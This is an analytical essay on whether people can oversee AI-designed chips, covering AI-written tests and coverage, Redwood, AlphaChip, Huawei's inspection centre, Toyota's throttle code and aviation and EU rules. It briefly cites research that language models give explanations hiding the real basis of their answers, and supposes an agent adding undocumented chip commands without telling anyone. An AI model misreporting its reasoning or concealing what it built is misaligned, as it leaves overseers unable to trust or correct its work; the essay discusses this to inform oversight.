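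The AI models received the correct design and its requirements, but not the faulty versions. They had to write tests of 4 to 128 steps, which could set inputs, wait for clock ticks and state the expected outputs. The researchers planned to run each test on the correct design first, in two simulators, and discard it if the correct design failed. They would then run the remaining tests unchanged on the faulty versions and record a blind spot whenever a test missed a fault despite running at least 90% of the lines of code and switching at least 80% of the signals.

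The experiment never produced that count. Three models made 1,860 attempts, and the company providing the models accepted 1,857 of the responses, but only nine met the rules of the program that was supposed to run them. Xiao and colleagues traced the gap to a rule about resetting the circuit, which they had left out of their instructions to the models. The figure of nine is therefore almost no evidence of how well AI writes tests.

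It does give an accidental example of a shared omission. Before the main run, the researchers tried out the format with a sample response. That trial didn't check the reset rule either, so everything appeared to work even though the sample broke the rule.

For comparison, they used a simple non-AI program that built tests from a fixed template. It caught 36 of the 124 faults with 32 steps, 75 with 64 steps and 78 with 128. The last doubling caught only three more, so the remaining 46 probably required tests aimed at them or better statements of what should happen.

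A chip company could judge its AI-written tests by planting faults in the design. Someone would secretly alter the design, run the tests and count how many alterations the tests caught. This measures the tests much more directly than coverage does, and it works even if nobody can explain the design. But it can't detect a misread specification, because it treats the original design as correct.

### Redwood

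In August 2026 Architect Labs announced Redwood, a processor for running AI models in devices such as robots and drones. According to *Redwood* (2026), the company's paper, two architects wrote a high-level specification and AI did all the lower-level work in under two weeks. It wrote the RTL code, the test environments, the formal proofs, the firmware, and the programs that run an AI model's calculations on the chip. When the architects changed the specification, the system rebuilt and rechecked the design in under 48 hours.

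Every block reached 95% coverage. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article, explains that this applies to both the code and the listed behaviours. The code figure is fairly informative because a tool can count the lines that ran. The behaviour figure depends on who wrote the list. If AI wrote it from its own reading of the specification, which seems likely since it wrote the test environments, the tests covered 95% of what the AI thought worth testing. Coverage of each block also shows little about how the blocks work together.

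Architect Labs went further and ran the design on an FPGA, a rewritable chip of the kind Thompson used. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, identifies the FPGA as an AMD Versal running at 250 megahertz. At that speed, the design completes 900 billion clock ticks an hour, far more than a simulation could. The first version to move from simulation to the FPGA showed no errors, according to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*.

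The FPGA version ran language models from the Llama and Qwen families. This is a useful test because the correct results don't depend on how Redwood's AI interpreted the specification. Anyone can run the same model on ordinary hardware and check whether it calculates the same numbers. Fluent text alone would be weaker evidence, since a language model may still write well when its arithmetic is slightly wrong.

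An FPGA can't show how fast the manufactured chip will be. On a small Qwen model, the FPGA version of Redwood produced 12.1 tokens (fragments of words) a second, while Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano produced 28. Redwood's advertised 1.75-fold advantage comes from a projection of 49 tokens a second for the finished chip, which Architect Labs is now preparing to have manufactured. Scaling the FPGA's result up to the Nvidia chip's clock speed gives almost exactly that figure. Frostbite, the company's later design, lost three-eighths of its clock speed between early synthesis and the final layout. The same loss would leave Redwood at about 31 tokens a second, slightly ahead of Nvidia's 28.

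### Systems that verify themselves

The start-up Cognichip sells a system that writes RTL code and tests it. "Our system is self-verified", its chief product officer, Stelios Diamantidis, says in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. He wants designers to focus on design and leave the checking to the system.

Cognichip's main example is a project for an unnamed customer, which supplied a 55-page description of the circuit's internal organisation. Working with one engineer, Cognichip's system wrote the RTL code and the tests, ran simulations, corrected errors and reached more than 90% coverage in ten days. The company estimates that a full team would have needed about 20 weeks. Tom's Hardware notes that Cognichip hasn't disclosed how complex the design was. The system doesn't produce layouts, so engineers still need conventional tools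 for layout and sign-off, as they did for Jalapeño.

Siemens (2026) announced a different scheme with Nvidia in July, under a similar slogan. Its "self-verifying" agents propose each step, and a conventional tool must approve it before the next begins. Hertz (2026), in *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows*, explains that language models' plausible output may be wrong and that errors accumulate over many steps. A timing analyser or circuit simulator, by contrast, calculates its answer from physics and factory data, and gives the same answer every time.

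This makes the Siemens scheme the stronger of the two for questions such as whether a signal arrives on time. A timing analyser doesn't use the specification's prose, so it can't repeat the model's errors in interpreting it. But physics doesn't determine whether software should be allowed to write to address 4. To check what a design does, Siemens has its agents use a "golden test harness", a trusted set of tests and expected results. If AI writes that harness, the Siemens scheme has the same weakness as Cognichip's.

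Conventional tools can also receive bad data. In Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026), an engineer asks an agent to measure every cell in a library, fix any problems and ask no questions, because the engineer is going to bed. The agent must record how fast each cell works under different temperatures, voltages and manufacturing conditions. Later tools rely on these records being correct. Hertz warns that a timing tool can't detect a wrong entry and may approve a chip that is too slow.

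The agent does check its work with a circuit simulator, which should catch many such errors. The engineer could also remeasure a random sample in the morning. But even if all the entries in a sample of 300 were correct, the library's error rate could be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 errors in a library with a million entries.

### Explanations written by AI

An AI system can also explain its design to a reviewer. In *Revolution or Hype?*, which brings together the views of a panel of chip-design experts, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers can validate a proposed change or bug fix much more easily if they can see the reasoning behind it. They think that without such reasoning, AI may remain only an adviser.

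Explanations can also make people too trusting. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, they made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. The participants were judging reviews and exam questions, not circuits, but a tired engineer at the end of a project may well react the same way.

A model's account of how it reached a design may also be false. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A chip reviewer can often ignore this problem, because a model's description of what a circuit does can be accurate even if its account of how it designed the circuit is false.

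Such a description consists largely of claims that engineers can test. If one claim is that ordinary software can never change the key, they can try to prove it with a formal tool. If another is that a component makes the chip faster, they can remove the component and measure the difference, as Gupta and colleagues did with ArchAgent's policies. They can also ask the model what the circuit will do in an untried case, then simulate that case. But they can't test a claim that a component "improves robustness" until someone specifies which failures the component prevents.

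Concrete explanations can expose a misreading that the tests share. For example, a tool could extract from the circuit the complete list of addresses that software may write to: 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The architect would see the mistake at once, even if they couldn't read the code. A summary that repeats the phrase "up to address 4" would not reveal the mistake.

### What the reviewer can still judge

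Hickey's processor is the best evidence that AI extends what a reviewer can do. Expert teams took years to build earlier systems with machine-checked proofs across several layers, or for major components such as an operating-system kernel. Hickey built his in five weeks with consumer AI products. Gadde and colleagues also think answering specific questions from agents takes less mental effort than reviewing a whole design by hand, but they concede that reviewers must learn how the agents reason and where they tend to fail.

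But faster work leaves people less time to notice problems. A team of ten that spends 20 weeks on a design puts in about 1,000 working days, compared with ten for Cognichip's engineer. Much of the team's time goes into routine coding, but people also find contradictions in a specification while trying to build what it describes. An engineer who sees only a coverage figure and a list of passed tests may have the authority to stop the chip but has little basis for deciding whether to do so.

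The two engineers differ mainly in what they can check for themselves. Hickey could read what the agents had proved and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proofs, which didn't depend on the agents' judgement. A reviewer of AI-written tests can come closer to Hickey's position by writing the expected results for the most important cases and having a colleague plant faults. This takes time, but much less than designing the chip.

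Judging an AI's solution also takes experience, which AI may make harder to acquire. According to Lee and colleagues, engineers need to have struggled with timing, power and verification at least once before they can do this. They warn that universities could train designers who "can specify what they want but cannot recognize when the result is wrong". They suggest that exams taken without AI could count for 80 to 90% of a course grade, and they want teachers to discourage students from using AI to generate both a circuit and its tests.

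## What secrecy prevents and what inspectors with access achieve

The argument's third premise, that outsiders can't check designs because owners keep them secret, is too strong if taken literally. Researchers have found leaks in Intel and AMD processors without the design files, and any customer can measure a chip's speed and power use. But outsiders can't prove a property of RTL code they don't have, or compare a chip with a layout they haven't seen.

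### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip arranges macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories, within one block of a chip. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes the method. AlphaChip places the macros on a grid one at a time. A second program fits the small gates around them, and a formula scores the layout on estimated wire length, wire crowding and component density. Over many attempts, AlphaChip learns which placements score well.

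Google trained the program for 48 hours on 20 blocks of its TPU processors, then allowed it at most six hours on each of five new blocks. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that its layouts were as good as or better than human ones on all the important measures, and that the human layouts had taken months.

The detailed results are less one-sided. In all five blocks, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less in AlphaChip's layout than in the human one. In the first block, for example, it was 84 trillionths of a second late instead of 136. But in three blocks, the total lateness of all signals was greater in AlphaChip's layout. AlphaChip's layouts needed less power in three blocks and more in two, and the same was true of wire.

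Outsiders could not repeat the comparison, because Mirhoseini and colleagues withheld the details of the five blocks "for confidentiality reasons". Google released code in January 2022. The Register (2023) reports that a correction to the paper in March 2022 linked to some of it. The release included one public test circuit, an open processor core called Ariane, but none of the TPU blocks. Two of the program's functions came only in compiled form, which people can run but not easily read.

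Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, worked out what the two functions did and ran Google's code on public circuits. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they found that the code generally did worse than human designers, a commercial program from Cadence, and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, moves and swaps components at random, keeps every change that helps, and sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to escape a dead end.

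Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego group had not tested their method, AlphaChip. The group had skipped the training on earlier blocks, and AlphaChip's main advantage is that it learns from them. On Ariane, an untrained version took 48 hours to get close to what a trained one reached in six. They wrote that the group had also used 26 processes to collect practice attempts instead of Google's 512, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and stopped training too early. Its circuits were for 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing, while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres.

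These are serious objections to the 2023 experiment, but Google's secrecy was partly to blame for the missing training. Google had not released a trained model or the TPU blocks used to train it, and its instructions said that training from scratch gave results comparable to the published ones. Goldie and colleagues answer that the code had always let people train a model on their own circuits.

The researcher Igor Markov criticised the *Nature* paper in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He wrote that Google had reported results for only five blocks out of many, and that outsiders could not tell whether those five were typical or how closely they resembled the 20 training blocks. He also accused Google's researchers of misreporting and other questionable research practices. Goldie and colleagues, who have an obvious interest in the outcome, deny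 this. They point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose that he had co-written one of the two studies he was analysing.

*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 and had the paper reviewed again. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor told them the following April that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Markov objected that the addendum's new results came from another undisclosed TPU block.

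Google released a trained model on the same day, as Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced. Google did not release the circuits used to train the model, so anyone who tests it on a public circuit can't be certain that it wasn't trained on that circuit. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine that published Markov's article, reported in 2024 that it had asked Google for results on public test circuits and received none.

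Google's best evidence comes from an internal blind study in May 2020. Engineers ranked unlabelled layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, with 3 ties. Against another, it won on 15 and lost on 1, with 4 ties. Goldie and colleagues don't name the programs because the vendors' licences prohibit public comparisons.

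They also report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in a third, called Trillium. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts on unimportant blocks, since companies like to use their own inventions. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a multi-billion-dollar project, and Google does seem unlikely to knowingly slow down its own chips. But the numbers don't show how much better the layouts were than the alternatives.

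To answer the objections, the San Diego group then repeated its tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. This time Cheng and colleagues started from Google's trained model, raised the number of collecting processes from 26 to 256, used twice the recommended amount of training and added 7-nanometre circuits. They got a slightly better score on Google's public circuit than Google had published, which is good evidence that they were running the program properly.

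These are their results for a 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot, an open processor design with four cores:

| Method | Length of wire | Total lateness of signals | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from Google's trained model | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| Cadence's program | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes |
| Human designers | 6.5 m | 357 ns | under 12 hours |

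At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $1,900 and the simulated annealing run about $31. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on masks would care little about that difference and much more about the quality of the layout.

AlphaChip did badly on BlackParrot. Over nine tests, AlphaChip beat simulated annealing on total lateness more often than not, but it needed more wire in seven. Cadence's program needed the least wire in eight of the nine. Even with the same machine, circuit and settings, one AlphaChip training run could succeed and the next fail.

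Part of the trouble may be the score AlphaChip learns from. Cheng and colleagues compared the scores of 30 AlphaChip layouts of one circuit with measurements of the finished layouts. On a scale where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated, the score's agreement was 0.40 with wire length but only 0.09 with total lateness, so a layout with a better score was hardly more likely to have better timing.

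As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by anyone outside Google. The title of an April 2026 paper, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, implies that reinforcement learning has not yet reached that level. The evidence on public circuits therefore favours the critics.

It doesn't settle what happened on the TPUs. AlphaChip may suit Google's blocks better than the public ones, as the blind study suggests, but nobody outside Google can check this or tell how much the layouts improved the finished chips. Secrecy also limited the critics. Their 7-nanometre tests used a research model of a manufacturing process, and for a real 12-nanometre process they could publish only relative figures, to protect the factory's data. Goldie and colleagues complain that the San Diego group never sent them some of the files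 behind its 2023 results, despite more than ten requests.

Goldie and Mirhoseini now run Ricursive, a chip-design start-up that has raised more than $300 million. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that AlphaChip has contributed to four generations of TPU. The founders said that AlphaChip once arranged components in a ring, which surprised the engineers until it proved to work better. Ricursive's own program produces wavy layouts, which the founders promise to share more about later. For now, outsiders have only the founders' description of these designs.

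The whole dispute was about performance. Neither side suggested that AlphaChip's layouts made a TPU calculate wrongly or gave it an unwanted function. Moving a memory block changes how far signals travel but doesn't change what the logic does, and Google's engineers could run every standard check on the result. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about safety. An inspector looking for an unwanted function would need the files that Google withheld, but wouldn't need to know whether a human could have made a better layout.

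People at Google who had the files also disagreed. A second group, which included Markov, had access to TPU blocks and Google's internal code, and concluded that simulated annealing did better. In 2022 a Google review committee decided that the group's experiments did not support its claims and declined to approve the paper for publication.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Outsiders have sometimes had long and deep access to a company's secret designs, and one of the most thorough examples involves software. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei, a major supplier to Britain's telephone networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. Huawei paid for the centre, where British staff with government security clearance examined the company's equipment and source code. From 2014 an Oversight Board, led by the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, reported on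 the work each year.

Inspectors had already had access for years when the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded, in its *2016 Annual Report*, that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its *2017 Annual Report*, published in July 2018, the board could offer "only limited assurance". It said that the centre had done its technical work properly and that this work had exposed the new concerns.

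One of the main concerns was whether the code that inspectors read matched the code in the equipment. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary, the ones and zeros that telephone companies install and their machines run. If Huawei had shown the inspectors one version of the source code and compiled another, they could have reviewed it flawlessly and learned nothing about the network.

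Inspectors can check whether the installed binary matches the source they inspected by compiling that source again and comparing the two binaries bit by bit. The binaries can differ even when the source is the same, because compilers may insert the date or folder names, and a different compiler version or setting can change thousands of instructions without changing what the program does. Huawei's build process was so complicated that the centre could not reliably reproduce it. After long work on four products, the inspectors had succeeded with one by early 2019, in a version that no British operator had yet installed.

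Chip inspectors would face the same problem but have a better tool for part of it. They wouldn't need to reproduce the list of gates exactly, because equivalence checking can show whether a different list matches the RTL code they have read. They would have difficulty later, when they have to use a microscope to check that the silicon matches the layout.

The faults in Huawei's code were mostly signs of careless work. The board's *2018 Annual Report*, published in March 2019, described a product with 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and replace every affected copy.

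Another fault involved functions that copy data between parts of memory. The older ones don't check whether the data will fit, so an attacker may be able to overwrite adjacent memory. Safer versions take the available size as an extra input. In places, Huawei's programmers had defined a function with "safe" in its name that discarded this input and called the old function. A manager who counted the names would have concluded that the team was following the rules, but an inspector who read the definition could see that it wasn't. Ordinary use of the equipment would probably not have revealed this.

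Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's summary, quotes the board's description of "serious and systematic defects" and notes that officials did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) went further and said the report confirmed that its equipment contained no backdoors. The report did not establish that, because officials were explaining only the defects they knew about. There was so much poor code, and so little of it had been matched to equipment in use, that the inspectors could easily have missed a deliberate weakness. An intruder might not need one, since accidental weaknesses can serve just as well.

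The inspectors could find faults but could not make Huawei fix them. Huawei promised to transform its software engineering, but the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported that software quality had not improved overall during 2020, despite progress on matching source code to binaries.

The British government had more power. IT World Canada reports that in July 2020 it barred operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year. The immediate reason was that American sanctions were about to cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers, and the government no longer believed it could assure the security of equipment built with replacement chips. Years of access to the source code had not prepared the inspectors to vouch for products with different chips.

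### Two readings of Toyota's throttle software

Two teams of experts can also read the same company's code and disagree. After drivers in the United States reported that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own, the government asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be responsible. NASA's engineers studied more than 280,000 lines of software, used tools that search code for errors, and tested cars. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle wide enough to explain the dangerous cases. They added that this did not prove that no such fault existed.

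Michael Barr, an expert on the software inside machines, reached a different conclusion as a witness in an Oklahoma lawsuit. The case concerned a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, killing a passenger and injuring the driver. Barr and his colleagues studied Toyota's source code for more than a year in a guarded room without an internet connection. In October 2013 he told the jury that the software was defective and had more likely than not caused the crash.

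His account was roughly that the car's main processor divided its work into tasks, one of which calculated the throttle position and also ran several of the safety checks. If a single bit in memory changed, that task could stop while the others carried on. The throttle might then stay open, and the checks that should have detected this would have stopped too. Engineers tested this by deliberately changing the memory in a Camry, and the results supported his account.

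The two teams had worked from different information. Barr said NASA had believed that the processor's memory could detect and correct changed bits, which was not true of the 2005 Camry. Toyota had put peak use of the stack, a critical part of memory, at 41%, but Barr calculated at least 94%. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite neighbouring data, including the data that keeps tasks running. Barr also said he had the software for a second chip that was supposed to monitor the first, and that NASA had not examined it.

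NASA and Barr also had different questions to answer. NASA was looking for a fault that could explain drivers' reports across many cars, while Barr, a paid expert for the plaintiffs, had to say what had probably happened in one crash. He showed convincingly that the software could fail dangerously. The evidence that it did so in the 2007 crash is much weaker, because switching off the car erases a changed bit and leaves nothing to examine. The jury held Toyota responsible and awarded $3 million in damages. Toyota, which denied that its software was to blame, then settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

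Toyota's engineers had written the throttle software and could presumably explain what each task was for. NASA's team was highly qualified and had the main program, but it was wrong about some of the hardware. A chip inspector can make the same kind of mistake by reading one block's RTL code and accepting the owner's description of the blocks around it. Access to a design is useful only if it covers the parts the conclusion depends on, and an outsider may not know at first which parts those are.

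### VerCore

The start-up Verkor promised to let everyone inspect its AI-designed processor, VerCore. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that worked from a 219-word list of requirements for 12 hours without human help. The agent wrote the RTL code and the tests, fixed errors, and produced several versions of a layout for the small processor, which should be able to run Linux at about 1.5 gigahertz. According to the March 2026 paper, the RTL code and the scripts needed to rebuild the layout "will be publicly available". OpenAI's posts about Jalapeño contain no comparable material.

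VerCore would be a good subject for outside review. It uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, so anyone can look up what each instruction should do. The agent compared its design with Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator. Reviewers could repeat that comparison with test programs the agent never saw, and could try to prove that individual instructions always work correctly. They could also run the scripts and check whether the layout follows from the code. The British inspectors struggled to do the equivalent check on Huawei's software.

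*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Verkor's follow-up paper from May, acknowledges an objection from people in the industry that open RISC-V processors may have been in the training data of the language models behind the agent, which would have made its task easier. Reviewers with access to VerCore's RTL code might also settle this dispute, by searching the code for passages that closely resemble those designs. Close copying would make the design less impressive but probably easier to check, since engineers already know how the originals work. The paper also concedes that the first agent reasoned poorly about architecture and timing and needed very precise specifications.

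It isn't clear whether Verkor has released the files, and no independent review of VerCore appears to have been published. Even if the files are available, someone has to choose to spend weeks on a processor that nobody sells. Huawei paid a permanent staff to read its code, and Barr's team was paid through a lawsuit. Publishing a design lets people review it, but doesn't give them a reason to do so or any authority over the result.

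The third premise is true of most commercial AI-designed chips today, but only because their owners have chosen to keep the designs secret. An owner could admit a few inspectors under a confidentiality agreement and still keep the design from competitors. The inspectors would need the specification, the RTL code, the layout and some finished chips, and a way to show that these all belong to the same product. They could then look for faults that no customer could find. Whether anyone acted on their findings would depend on who had the power to delay the chip or refuse to buy it.

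## What regulators and courts can demand to see

Aviation authorities, product regulators, courts and large buyers can sometimes obtain information that a chip's owner keeps secret, or refuse the chip if the owner discloses too little. Their powers depend on where people use the chip and what it could damage, so the same processor could face close examination in an aircraft and none in its owner's data centre. None of the main rules applies simply because AI designed the chip.

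### Design tools in aviation and cars

Aircraft makers have had to justify their use of design software for more than twenty years. DO-254, an industry standard from April 2000, sets out how to develop electronics for aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that a design meets the safety rules. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) adds guidance on chips. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, gives matching guidance in *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020). A company may use a different method if it is equally safe and EASA approves it.

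How much a company must do depends on what a failure could cause. Level A is for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and level D is for those whose failure would be a minor problem. The FAA's guidance covers levels A to C.

Under DO-254, a company first identifies each design tool, its version and its task. If someone checks the tool's output by independent means, the company doesn't have to qualify the tool by producing evidence that it is reliable. Semiconductor Engineering's *What You Need To Know About Qualifying Tools For DO-254 Programs* explains that without such a check, the company needs a basic qualification for a verification tool at level A or B, and a more demanding one for a design tool. The difference makes sense because a design tool can put an error into the chip, while a verification tool can only miss one. A tool's good record also counts as evidence, but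 the FAA does not accept it as the only evidence for a design tool.

Suppose an AI model rewrites a multiplier for a flight computer, and an equivalence checker proves that the new version matches the old, trusted one. The company then doesn't have to qualify the model, and nobody has to explain the new circuit. The same approach would suit Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits.

An AI that writes RTL code from a prose specification is harder to accommodate, because there is no trusted circuit to compare with its output. The independent check has to cover every error the tool could introduce, so the company would need tests or proofs for all the requirements. At levels A and B, engineers must also review how the detailed design traces back to those requirements, so someone has to be able to point to the code that carries out each one. That is a limited kind of explanation, but a design that nobody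 could divide into parts with known purposes might fail the review even if it passed every test.

The same guidance offers some protection against unspecified functions. If a company uses code coverage to analyse a level A or B chip, it has to account for any code that its requirements-based tests don't reach. This analysis would probably reveal a hidden debugging command, but it would miss the faulty permission check at address 4 because every line of that check ran.

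The FAA's guidance also affects AI-written tests. Tools that only record which lines of code have run are exempt from qualification, but a tool loses this exemption if it generates the tests and also uses coverage to decide when the requirements have been verified. Reviewers must confirm that each test suits its requirement, and at levels A and B the check that the requirements are correct and complete must also be independent. Cognichip calls its system "self-verified", but that claim would not satisfy these rules. DO-254 is too old to address two AI agents that run on the same model. A careful regulator should not treat such agents as independent, because they can misread a requirement in the same way.

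Cars have a similar standard, ISO 26262, which carmakers usually impose on suppliers by contract. Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* describes the two ratings that together determine whether a company must qualify a tool. The first is whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. The second is how likely the company is to prevent or catch the malfunction.

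| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Confidence in catching its mistakes | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | None |
| Yes | High | None |
| Yes | Medium | Required |
| Yes | Lower than medium | Required, by stricter methods |

The rating depends on how the company uses the tool, so an AI model that proposes layouts might need qualification at one company but not at another that checks every layout thoroughly. Siemens points out that the rating applies to tools a company builds for itself as well as those it buys. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support For ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, a company can support a claim of high confidence by adding a second tool or reviewing the results by hand, but rarely with the tool alone. The article criticises vendors who base the claim on a chain of their own products. A supplier that sold an AI design tool,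 an AI testing tool and the program that judged them both would be open to the same criticism.

If the company does have to qualify an AI tool, one of the standard's four methods is to show that the tool has worked well before. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* explains that the earlier use must have had the same purpose and similar conditions. That will be difficult to show for language models, because their developers replace them every few months. DO-254 requires a company to record which version of a tool it used, but the provider of an online model may change it without notice.

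Neither standard bans secret chips. The FAA acknowledges that aircraft makers usually can't see the design data of the chips they buy, and that testing every configuration of a complex chip is impractical. Makers have to compensate by studying the manufacturer's list of known faults, working out how the functions they use could fail, and considering how long the chip has been in wide use. At levels A and B they must also show that functions they don't use cannot interfere with those they do, which is only possible for functions they know about.

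A newly designed chip has no long record of use, whether a person or an AI designed it. If the evidence for the chip is too weak, the FAA can refuse to approve the aircraft that uses it. The aircraft maker then has to persuade the chip's owner to disclose more, or else find other evidence or choose another chip, so the FAA doesn't need to order the owner to disclose anything.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

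The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers a wide range of hardware and software, including chips sold separately, if people can be expected to connect the product to a device or network. It exempts products made exclusively for defence, as well as cars, medical devices, certified aviation products and marine equipment, which have their own rules.

The Act applies only to products that someone supplies commercially on the EU market. Jalapeño, the best-documented case of AI in chip design, is probably outside the Act if OpenAI keeps the chip in its own data centres and sells customers only the use of its language models.

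Manufacturers must assess their product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect it from unauthorised access, and limit the ways an attacker could reach it. They also have to check that components from other companies don't weaken its security. They must keep technical documents that describe the design and development as far as necessary, along with the risk assessment and test results, and give these to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish them. Manufacturers aren't required to explain why a circuit has the form it does.

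Manufacturers assess most products themselves. Some chips need more than self-assessment, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines which ones.

| Kind of chip | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Connected chip with no special security role | The manufacturer |
| Processor, microcontroller, custom chip or FPGA that helps secure other products | The manufacturer if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
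| Tamper-resistant processor or microcontroller | An outside body |
| Secure element, such as the chip in a payment card | An outside body |

A chip belongs in the second row if it has functions such as encryption or key storage that protect something beyond the chip itself. A European security certificate can sometimes replace the other procedures. In the most common form of outside assessment, experts examine the technical documents and a sample of the product. They could learn a lot about an AI-designed chip this way, but only if the documents are detailed enough. A phone doesn't need outside assessment merely because it contains a chip that does.

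The Act's strongest provision against secrecy gives national authorities access to internal documents. If authorities need these to judge whether a product meets the requirements, they can make a reasoned request for whatever they need to assess its design, development and production. They can order the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a product that breaks the rules. They can even act against a product that complies, if it poses a significant security risk and also endangers people's health or another public interest. Authorities may ask the EU's cybersecurity agency for technical help, which they would need with a large chip.

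These powers are not fully in force yet. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* sets out the dates:

- Since 11 June 2026, the rules for appointing outside assessment bodies have applied.
- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents, within 24 hours of learning of them. This includes products already on sale.
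- From 11 December 2027, the Act applies in general. Products already on the market by then are exempt from most of it unless someone substantially modifies them.

A company that fails to report can be fined €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. The reporting duty helps only after someone has found a problem, and an undocumented command that nobody exploits doesn't trigger it.

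The ESP32, the Bluetooth chip with 29 undocumented commands, shows how the full Act could help. EU law generally treats each unit sold as a separate product, so new ESP32s would have to comply from December 2027 even though the design is older. An authority that suspected a problem could ask Espressif for its internal command list and risk analysis, which Tarlogic had no right to demand when it investigated the chip. The authority could ask for the same documents whether an engineer or an AI agent had added the commands, but the list might be incomplete if an agent had added them without telling anyone.

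The Act also allows EU countries to set stricter security requirements for products they buy for particular purposes, if the requirements are necessary and proportionate. A defence ministry could ask to see a chip's RTL code before signing a contract, and a seller that refused would lose the sale.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act looks like the obvious rule for AI-designed chips because it covers human oversight. It requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much.

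A chip-design tool based on a language model meets the Act's definition of an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces that definition, which covers machines that infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. RTL code would count as such an output. The Act can also apply to a tool in another country if people use its output in the EU.

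But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is to be used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. Chip design is not listed. The second is to be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws.

Ordinary chip-design tools fall outside Article 14 because they are not safety components under the Act. The Act's definition does include components whose failure endangers people, and a mistake by a tool that designs the chip for a medical pump could injure a patient. But a safety component has to be part of a product or of another AI system, and the design tool stays on the designer's computers when the pump goes to the hospital. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, further weakens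 the case for treating the tool as a safety component. Under its introductory text, a system intended solely for performance optimisation or automation has no safety function.

The finished chip usually falls outside the EU AI Act. A circuit that follows fixed rules is not an AI system just because an AI system designed it. If the chip runs a high-risk AI program, such as one that looks for tumours in hospital scans, Article 14 would require that a doctor can question and overrule the program's findings, but not that anyone review the chip's layout. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to describe the hardware it is meant to run on, but that description reveals far less about the chip than its RTL code would.

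Even this doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft. Article 2 of the amended AI Act exempts high-risk systems from most of the Act if they are in products covered by a second group of EU laws, which includes those on vehicles and aviation. Lawmakers are supposed to add suitable AI requirements to those laws instead.

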